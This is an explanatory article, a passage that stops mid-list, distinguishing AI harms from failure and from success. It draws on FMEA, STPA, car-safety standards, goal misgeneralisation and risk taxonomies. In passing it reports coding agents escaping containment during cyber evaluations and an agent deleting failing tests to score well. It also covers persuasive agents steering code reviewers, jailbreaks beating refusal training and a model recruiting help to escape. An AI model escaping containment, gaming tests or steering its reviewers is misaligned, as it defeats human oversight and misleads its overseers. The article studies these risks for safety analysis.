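# Harms from AI system failure and harms from AI system success in safety evaluation

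## Reliability and safety: where the distinction comes from

AI safety evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems to find out what harm they might do and how likely that harm is. A system can do harm by failing at a task or by succeeding at one. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a drug to give a child and it answers with ten times the right dose, while another person asks it how to make a poison and gets a correct recipe. Either answer could lead to a death, but the recipe is dangerous because it is correct, so a chatbot that knew less chemistry would have been safer in that case.

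The overdose is a harm from failure, which occurs because a system did not do what it was meant to do, whether through an error, a malfunction or biased output. A harm from success, such as the poisoning, occurs although, or because, a system competently did what somebody built it or asked it to do. Both terms presuppose a specification, a stated or implied account of what the system should do, and people can hold different ones. The poisoner got what he asked for, but the company that built the chatbot presumably wanted something else and would call his request misuse.

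An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system. A benchmark is an evaluation in a fixed, reusable form, usually a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Many benchmarks produce an error metric, a score that counts departures from correct or permitted behaviour. One example is the hallucination rate, the share of a chatbot's answers that contain invented facts. The wrong dose raises an error metric. The poison recipe is a correct answer on a chemistry exam, but it is an error on a test of whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, because the people who wrote that test included refusal in the specification.

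Testers also distinguish between capability and propensity evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, when testers try to get its best performance. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do without being pushed, such as deceiving users or going beyond its instructions. A chatbot might be able to give instructions for a dangerous task yet almost never volunteer them. Developers add safeguards to make a model's dangerous abilities harder to exploit. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict who gets access, but these measures don't remove the abilities themselves.

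### Leveson's argument

Engineers had a version of this debate about spacecraft, aircraft and chemical plants long before chatbots existed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gave the best-known account of it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She disputes an assumption she considers one of the most pervasive in engineering, that accidents will not happen if the parts of a system do not fail.

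Her case depends on definitions. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements, over time and under given conditions. A failure is an inability to perform the intended function, which the requirements define. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. So reliability, unlike safety, is relative to what somebody specified. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, there has been an accident, but the brakes did not fail, because they worked as their designers required.

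The accident she uses most is the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander was meant to slow its descent with engines and cut them as soon as sensors in its legs signalled touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave off brief false signals. This was normal and engineers expected it, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The accepted explanation is that the software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggest in *STPA Handbook* that the requirement may have been left out because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. Its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. Because the legs and the software both met their requirements, Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed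 to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

The lander is a slightly awkward precedent for harm from success, because its parts succeeded but the lander as a whole failed when it crashed. The book's example of a chemical plant is closer. The plant may produce its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area, either occasionally or continuously. The whole system does its job, but it harms the people who live nearby. Leveson separates the mission (make chemicals) from the constraints on how it may be pursued (do not poison the neighbours), so a plant can achieve its mission perfectly while violating the constraints.

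A system can also be safe but unreliable. A fail-safe machine may break down often, but it breaks down into a harmless state. Human operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are, strictly speaking, unreliable, but Leveson points to many cases in which they prevented an accident by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, following the training contributed to an accident. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does, it ruptures at a higher pressure and does more damage. Leveson therefore replaces the old assumption with the claim that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

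Rewording the requirements can remove this distinction only for harms that engineers have thought of. If they add "do not release toxins" to the plant's requirements, a release becomes a failure like any other, and they should add such requirements. But a count of failures includes only departures from the requirements already on the list, and the lander crashed because of something missing from that list.

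### Starting from parts, starting from losses

The disagreement has practical consequences for how engineers look for trouble in advance. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a long-standing reliability method with a record in the space shuttle programme and in American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out its steps. Analysts list everything a component or process has to do. For each function they write down the ways it could go wrong, which are the failure modes. They note the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10. They note the cause and score how often it is likely to occur. Then they look at the existing controls and score detection. The three scores, multiplied, give a single figure:

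risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A fault that scores 8, 3 and 5 has a product of 120, so it ranks above one that scores 4, 6 and 2, whose product is 48. The team then works down the list, deciding what to do about each fault. Rismani and colleagues describe the detection score as rising with the chance of detection, but the product only tracks risk if harder-to-spot faults get higher scores, which is how engineers normally do it.

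FMEA produces a useful ranked list of repairs. The difficulty is in the first two steps, because each row needs a function that somebody has listed and a way for that function to go wrong. Noise from the lander's legs was normal behaviour, so an analyst looking for faults in the legs had little reason to record it. Leveson concludes that FMEA is not appropriate for safety analysis.

Leveson's own alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with losses. Analysts first agree on which outcomes the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, from deaths to a leak of sensitive information. From these losses they derive hazards, which the handbook defines as system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Leveson and Thomas warn newcomers not to write hazards as failures. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, while two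 aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow is a hazard, whatever caused it. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as the requirement that aircraft keep their distance.

Next the analysts draw the control structure, a map showing what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a team or a program, and each acts on a picture of what it controls that may be out of date or wrong. Then the analysts work out how each command could become an unsafe control action. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four ways: the command isn't given when it is needed, giving it causes the hazard, it comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action might happen.

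*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) analyzes a spacecraft lost on landing. The crucial entry in the analysis is that the computer disables the thrusters while the craft is in the air because it wrongly registers the craft as being on the ground. An analyst can write this entry without assuming that anything is broken, by going through the commands and asking when "engines off" would be disastrous.

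### Both methods on one coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that does software work largely by itself. It reads files and writes and runs code. If it has network access, it also downloads packages and sends requests to other computers.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI and sort failure modes into four levels. The lowest is the technical component, which may give a wrong prediction or break when a connected tool changes its format. The second is the operating loop, in which the agent may pick the wrong tool, skip a check or retry endlessly. The third is the agent's conduct, such as acting outside its authorisation, and the fourth is the network of agents and people around it. An FMEA of the coding agent would therefore have rows for invented library functions, endless retries and commands outside the permitted folder, each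 with its three scores.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They chose STPA over FMEA, which they judged less suited to risks that emerge from interactions between components. The losses they consider include the theft of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. In their control structure, three controllers (a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself) act on the codebase. In one of the unsafe control actions, the safety team orders a shutdown of the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The stop command works, but it comes late because the company's decision procedure is slow or because the warning signal was waiting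 in a queue.

The table puts four events through both methods. The entries are illustrations in the spirit of these two papers.

| Event | In an FMEA | In an STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a library function that does not exist | A failure mode of code generation; tests usually catch it, so it ranks low | Appears only if it can lead to one of the listed losses |
| The agent repeats a failing network request thousands of times | A failure mode of the operating loop | An unsafe control action: the request goes on too long |
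| An engineer stops the agent after it has changed a live server | Probably no row, since the stop command works | An unsafe control action: the command comes too late |
| At its user's request, the agent writes a working attack and runs it on a stranger's server | No row, unless someone has listed "refuse such requests" as a function | An unsafe control action, provided that someone has listed the stranger's loss |

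The last row matters most here, and neither method handles it automatically. An FMEA team can add refusal as a function and treat compliance as a failure mode. People do stretch the method in this way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), for example, gives a sample row in which the component is a model's alignment training and the failure mode is that the model learns to deceive. But such a row covers only a failed safeguard. If the user passes the attack off as an authorised security test and the company's policy allows those, the agent follows the policy by complying, so the team has no failure to enter in the row even though the server goes down.

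STPA can also miss harms that are left off its list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues considered only losses from the developer's point of view and treated society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder, to keep the analysis from becoming too diffuse. That is a reasonable limit for a study of internal deployment, but for a product sold to the public, it could exclude the owner of the attacked server from the analysis.

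Describing an event as a failure can also hide the capability that made it possible. Pan and colleagues discuss cyber evaluations, run with the ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, in which agents defeated their nominal containment or used an open network route to affect real systems. They spread the episode over all four of their levels and put the agent's discovery of a way out on the lowest, technical component failure. Something did fail from the point of view of whoever built the containment, but finding the route took skill, and a weaker agent would have stayed inside. An engineer who responded to the "component failure" by making the agent better at its work would make the next escape more likely.

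One hazard in the study by Carlucci and colleagues is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. A company can create this mismatch overnight by switching to a more capable model while its monitoring stays tuned to the old one. The hazard can exist even when every part works as before, and the new model may well make fewer mistakes.

STPA does not rank the problems it finds. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately do not prioritise their findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would require operating data that AI companies do not publish. The method also does not measure how often the agent writes bad code. A team deciding what to fix first will still find the FMEA more useful.

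### The car industry's two standards

Car makers met the same problem when software began to steer and brake, and they divided it between two international standards. One of them, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and deals with malfunctions. CSA Group gives the current edition's scope as hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. BSI's text of the first edition explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

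That omission hardly matters for an airbag, but it matters a great deal for a car that has to recognise a pedestrian. An emergency braking system's software could mistake an overturned white lorry for bright sky even when the camera, wiring and processor are all in order. The car would then drive into the lorry although no part had malfunctioned.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses such cases. It concerns hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the specification of the function was inadequate or the components do not perform well enough to deliver it. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver who trusts a lane-keeping system enough to read a book.

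The car industry has accepted in a formal standard that a system can be dangerous without having a fault. This is only a partial precedent for AI, because an insufficiency is still a shortfall. Better perception would reduce the braking system's problem with the lorry, whereas the poison recipe becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more competent. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Someone who drives a working car into a crowd, the nearest automotive equivalent of the poisoner, is outside both standards. That is reasonable for cars, because criminal law and road barriers deal with such people and the car gives them no expertise they lacked. It is less so for a chatbot, which can provide that expertise. ISO currently lists the standard as due for revision.

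### Trying the methods on machine learning

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked the practitioners for first impressions of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Most welcomed both, largely because their own practice had so little structure. They found that FMEA alone took no account of the setting in which people would use a system. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and their values, but thought it would require more training and more coordination between teams. Several doubted that anyone could put a number on likelihood. One research scientist said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Another pointed out that the functions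 of a large model have no clear boundaries inside it, which makes it hard even to begin an FMEA of the model. Many expected product teams to resist both methods because those teams have an incentive to launch.

The study's participants were reacting to a description of the methods, and none had used them on a real product. Rismani and co-authors went further in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which concludes from three case studies that the concepts and steps of STPA apply readily to AI systems. They turned the result into a guideline called PHASE and tried it out with graduate students.

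Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general models. He noted that the developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. He then used STPA to analyze a published scenario in which an AI agent does research inside the company that built it, and concluded that the method can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a demonstration by one analyst on one scenario. The strongest practical evidence he cites is from a pilot at Google, outside AI safety, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing systems. Discovering those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major service incidents.

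Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison with the traditional methods, STPA has found all the scenarios the others found and many more. Leveson invented STPA and Thomas is one of its chief teachers, and their claim rests largely on studies of conventional engineered systems, so it is weak evidence about language models.

Work from 2026 is more concrete. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), Doshi, Hong and colleagues adapted the first steps of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, but names the treatment when it emails colleagues to explain. Listing events, updating an event and sending an email are each harmless, but together they leak private information. The team identified this leak as the loss to prevent and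 wrote rules, including one that no email may contain details private to someone other than its recipient. They then built a formal model of the system and had software check every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. The result is attractive, but it holds only for the formal model and depends on every piece of data carrying a correct privacy label. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with hazard analysis, and lists hazards such as unlogged model calls.

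Carlucci and colleagues supplemented STPA with a method for tracing how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident, which led them to a problem with code review. The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does, the human reviewer reads the explanation first, and the review drifts into confirming the agent's account. This can happen even when the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time, and a more persuasive agent would presumably make it worse. Carlucci and colleagues argue that capability evaluations, alignment benchmarks and propensity tests would reveal none of their findings, because the findings concern the organisation around the model. That seems right, but they worked from public documents, accept that other analysts might draw the system differently, and have not confirmed that any of these hazards occurs in practice.

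One doubt that the practitioners raised in 2022 was whether either method would work on a system with no defined application, or with a great many. That doubt has held up especially well, and later studies have mostly avoided the problem. Mylius studied an internal research agent, and Carlucci and colleagues studied an internal coding agent. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a calendar agent because they considered the scope of a general-purpose agent too wide for precise safety requirements. Leveson's definitions lead to the same difficulty, because no behaviour can count as a failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements. A public chatbot does have requirements, but the nurse, the poisoner and the company that runs it would each require different things of it.

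## Failure and success by whose purpose

Whether a system has failed depends on whose specification it is judged against. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. Political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. Korinek and Balwit class the outcome as a failure of social alignment, even though the model achieved the goal Mark gave it.

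*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) divides the parties further, into the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. It describes misalignment as favouring one of them at another's expense. The table lists judgements of four invented events from three of these standpoints.

| Event | The user | The developer | The people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoner tricks a chatbot into giving a correct recipe | Success | The refusal training failed | The victim dies |
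| A feed keeps people scrolling and polarises a country | Success, for those who enjoy it | Success: engagement is up | Harm, including to citizens who never use the network |
| A chatbot praises a weak business plan and gets a top rating | Success today, perhaps not once the money has gone | Success by ratings, failure by any rule against flattery | The family loses its savings |
| A guided missile hits a lawful target | Success | Success | Death or injury |

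Some developers now publish their own standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of tests for how well models follow it. A perfect score would mean that the models do what OpenAI wants, which is deliberately narrower than doing good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own. The standard also changes over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18 update to the Model Spec that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, so an answer that passed before that date could fail after it.

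### Four forms of harm from success

Harm from success takes different forms depending on whose purpose the harm serves.

Harm that serves the builder's purpose is harm by design. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a system tuned for harmful capabilities to a weapon, and gives the example of PoisonGPT, a model made to spread misinformation. It compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, with which people can also hurt someone, on purpose or through carelessness.

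Harm is misuse when it serves the user's purpose but not the developer's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse similarly, as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.

Sometimes the harm serves neither person's purpose, but the system is competently pursuing a wrong aim that it got from its training or instructions. This case is the hardest of the four to classify.

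Finally, a system can do exactly what its builder and users want while harming someone else, as with Mark's feed, without any malice or malfunction. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) mentions shift-scheduling software at Starbucks that matched staffing to each hour's business. The software gave managers the lean staffing they wanted but left workers with erratic, unpredictable hours.

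### The mulching proposal

The best-known thought experiment about harm by design is *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a mock research paper about a company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. Its algorithm searches social media data for people with few connections, a computer vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks researchers to make the system fair, accountable and transparent, the three values that much work on algorithmic ethics had settled on.

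The engineers first test the algorithm for fairness. On 900 photographs, it tags 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, after which the rate for every group lies between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the gap has narrowed only because the algorithm tags more people in other groups. This improves the fairness score and increases the number of people killed.

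For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects can discuss with a human operator whether the algorithm misjudged their age or social usefulness, but not whether people should be eaten at all. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of birthday cards received. In a deadpan discussion section, Keyes and co-authors concede that some readers may accuse them of treating every problem as one of implementation and ignoring whether killing the elderly is wrong in principle.

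The audit in the satire took the company's purpose as given in every metric, so no score could count against that purpose. This logical point holds even though a satire is an argument rather than evidence, and this one criticizes a purpose that is easy to condemn. Real auditors work under laws against murder, and real disputes usually concern purposes that decent people defend, such as catching benefit fraud.

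A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), applies the joke to language models. It aligns a mulching model with the values of 32 communities, so that each group is mulched at the rate its neighbours prefer. It then certifies the model with MulchBench, a suite of 4,000 scenarios that tests, among other things, whether the model refuses disallowed mulching requests. The model can pass every refusal test because the company decides what to disallow. In an earnest footnote, Hong and colleagues write that they do not think all alignment work is evil, but that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough.

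### Cases near the line

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. If the model responds to a request for a dangerous chemical recipe with accurate instructions, the safeguard has failed and the capability has succeeded. Nonsense instructions would count as the same error on a refusal test, but nobody could use them. Describing a jailbreak therefore requires measuring both the safeguard and the capability. Shah, Irpan and their co-authors use capability evaluations to find out whether a model needs safeguards against misuse, and red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, to find out whether they are sufficient.

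Specification gaming is a mismatch between what a designer wrote and what the designer meant. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for making all the tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent has succeeded by the written specification but failed by the intended one. According to Korinek and Balwit, someone who delegates a task has to work out what they want, convey it, and have the system turn it into action. Here the second step went wrong, though the agent may have carried out the third very well.

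A chatbot that pleases its user with flattery can meet one of that user's specifications and fail another. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions and intentions from the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests and their values. A high rating collected thirty seconds after the praise reveals a preference, but it can't establish whether the praise served the user's interests.

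*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, taken from law. When users have come to rely on a system that a developer controls, the relationship should be judged by the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A company that kept subscribers by flattering them would presumably breach at least two of these duties, even if its ratings were good.

A missile that hits its lawful target causes harm by design, whether or not the attack was justified. If the missile hits a school instead, the harm comes from failure. Better guidance makes a strike on the school less likely and deaths at the target more likely, so a high accuracy figure is evidence of less harm from failure but not of less harm by design.

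### When skills carry over and the goal does not

Specification gaming starts from a flawed instruction, but a trained system can also acquire a wrong aim when the instruction is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right. When they later moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

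This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent's abilities carry over to a new setting and the intended goal does not. Formally, trainers reward an objective *R*, but in the new setting the agent scores badly on *R* while appearing to optimise a different objective, *R′*. To separate this from mere flailing, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average,

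p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

meaning that the path is more probable if it came from something pursuing a goal than if it came from a mechanism with no goal. "Run right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing in the rewards favoured the intended goal.

Another of their experiments used a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

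A success rate alone can hide the problem by making it look as if an agent has half-learned a skill. In later work, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time without aiming for it. The difference may come only from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show why an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than a confused one. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It did more damage when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, because it followed that partner skilfully and kept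 collecting penalties. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

This case stretches the definition of harm from success, because nobody built or asked the agent to run at a wall. Its trainers would rightly call the result a failure. But as with misuse, the harm gets worse as the agent becomes more skilled. Langosco and colleagues observe that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

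These are small games, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But somebody had to realise that the coin's position mattered. Shah, Varma and co-authors also include a language model among their examples, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They describe its misgeneralised goal as being informative even when that is harmful.

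### Consistent error and scattered error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of what goes wrong in language models is consistent, like the run to the wall, and how much is scatter. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times. If the answer is B and the model always picks C, its error is all bias. If it picks A, C and D in turn, much of the error is variance. The split is

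error = bias² + variance

and their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A value of 0 means that every mistake is consistent, and 1 means that no mistake is. For multiple-choice questions, bias measures how far the model's average prediction is from the right answer, and variance measures how far individual predictions are from that average.

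The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software scored by unit tests (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to disconnection. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The clearest result was that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function, and found that increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady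 pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion needs care, because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and its successor has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 25% to 60%, although both bias and variance have fallen. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, asks why a high share should reassure anyone that a model will not pursue goals against their interests, and points out that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition. It also objects that the paper largely assumes away models that deceive on purpose.

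*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them, does not settle the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues grant that this grouping also selects for difficulty, but they partly answer the objection by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent at similar accuracy. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" lumps together problems with different causes and fixes.

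For harm from success, the formula has a more basic limit. It measures distance from a target, so a correct poison recipe, scored as chemistry, has no bias and no variance. Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge this by splitting bias again:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from the intended one

They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate where people specify objectives badly, since the other sources of error shrink as models improve. A very capable model would then do exactly what its training rewarded, and the remaining harm would come from what people had chosen to reward.

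### Is the distinction empty?

If every standpoint has its own specification, a sceptic can argue that harm from success is only harm from failure seen from the wrong chair. The argument goes like this:

1. A system fails when it departs from a specification.
2. A specification can be implied, and anybody the system affects can hold one.
3. People who suffer a harm have at least an implied specification that rules it out.
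4. So every harm is a failure by somebody's specification.
5. A distinction that puts every case on the same side is useless.

Scott and Yampolskiy adopt Leveson's definition of failure, yet their list of failures includes Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They note that the software has exactly its intended effect, but label it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful. The censorship is a serious harm, but calling it a failure obscures the fact that making the software work better would increase that harm.

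The third premise is open to challenge, since people sometimes knowingly accept a risk, as patients do with a drug's side effects. But the argument mainly goes wrong between the fourth step and the fifth. "Failure" is relative to a specification, as "north" is relative to a location, and it is still useful for sorting cases once an evaluator states whose specification the test uses. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reject defining a working product as one that meets its stakeholders' expectations. They consider that definition too broad because it mixes questions of performance with wider questions of ethics.

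The distinction also matters because the two kinds of harm require different measurements and sometimes opposite remedies. Evaluators would use an error metric for the wrong drug dose and a capability evaluation for the poison recipe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues sort risks by the measures that would reduce them, and the first remedy they list for an AI's honest mistakes is to improve its capabilities. For misuse, they consider removing the dangerous capability altogether, though they report that nobody has managed this well and that it might impair legitimate uses. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes a related distinction among a model's own errors. It lists misaligned goals and execution errors as different risks with different mitigations, and its example of misaligned goals is an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

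Remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider hypothetical systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system might take control from its operators if it does not share their goals, but one that does share them will serve an operator who wants to take control from everyone else. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

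This reply has weak points. Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it escape. Monitoring and access controls help against both malicious users and misaligned models. Preventing jailbreaks is largely ordinary failure reduction, since it means lowering a safeguard's error rate. Side effects such as polarisation have no standard remedy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues classify harms that arise from the interaction of many people and systems separately, as structural risks, and note that each often needs its own approach.

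A more modest test holds up better. It asks whether a more capable system would have done more or less harm, with everything else unchanged. A more capable system would have avoided the wrong dose, but it would have made the poison more effective. The answer is less clear for specification gaming, because a more capable coding agent might understand what its designer meant or might find a subtler way to cheat.

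### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. They argue that AI's critics, like its sellers, tend to assume that the products work, and that this draws attention away from people already hurt by broken systems. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. A New York transit agency's facial recognition pilot had a reported error rate of 100%, but the programme went ahead.

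To show the range of such problems, they examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the failures into four groups. Some products attempt impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others are badly engineered, break down after deployment, or come with false claims about what they can do. In the last group, Amazon promoted its facial recognition to police with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, then said after criticism that police should use 95% or 99%.

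Raji and colleagues object to fairness audits that never test whether a system works, much as Keyes and colleagues' mulching satire mocked audits that ignore whether it should exist. Auditors of hiring tools, for example, check whether protected groups are selected at similar rates, but rarely check whether the tool can identify a good employee. Raji and colleagues think it is often easier to settle whether a system works than whether it should exist. People have to weigh a working product's harms against its benefits, but a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, and consumer protection law already gives regulators some power to act against it.

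Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases for being failures, from a database of more than 800 incidents, so the cases cannot show that failure is the most common source of harm. In 2022 they also called fears of losing control of an AI system extremely premature and thought that discussions of misuse overrated language models. The escapes from containment that Pan and colleagues discuss have since made that judgement outdated. The warning about broken products remains sound. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists product functionality as a separate risk of general-purpose AI, and notes that laboratory tests may miss such problems because some appear only in real use.

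## How risk taxonomies and incident records sort harms

Most schemes for classifying AI harms sort them by who, if anyone, intended the harm. Readers usually have to infer from the category whether the system worked. This is easy when a malicious person uses a working tool, but much harder when a working system causes harm that nobody wanted.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, AI risks were commonly divided into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when the motive is malicious, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. One of their examples of misuse is a phishing attack aided by a deepfake, which is a realistic but synthetic photo, video or audio recording. Their typical accident is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. In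 these two examples, the misuse is a harm from system success and the accident is a harm from system failure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the division leaves out harm from technologies that nobody misuses and that "behave just as intended". They mention the railways of 1914. According to one well-known interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the First World War. The AI equivalent would be a system that helps one state track another's missile submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, and better tracking would increase that pressure.

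They call a risk structural if changing one person's behaviour would not have made much difference. By contrast, stopping a malicious user prevents misuse, and a more careful engineer prevents an accident.

This test applies whether or not the system worked, so structural causes can also lie behind failures. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

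Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* puts negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

### Intent, malfunction and use

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into a database at MIT. They code the cause of each risk on three axes:

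- Entity: a human, an AI system, or an interaction between them (or unclear).
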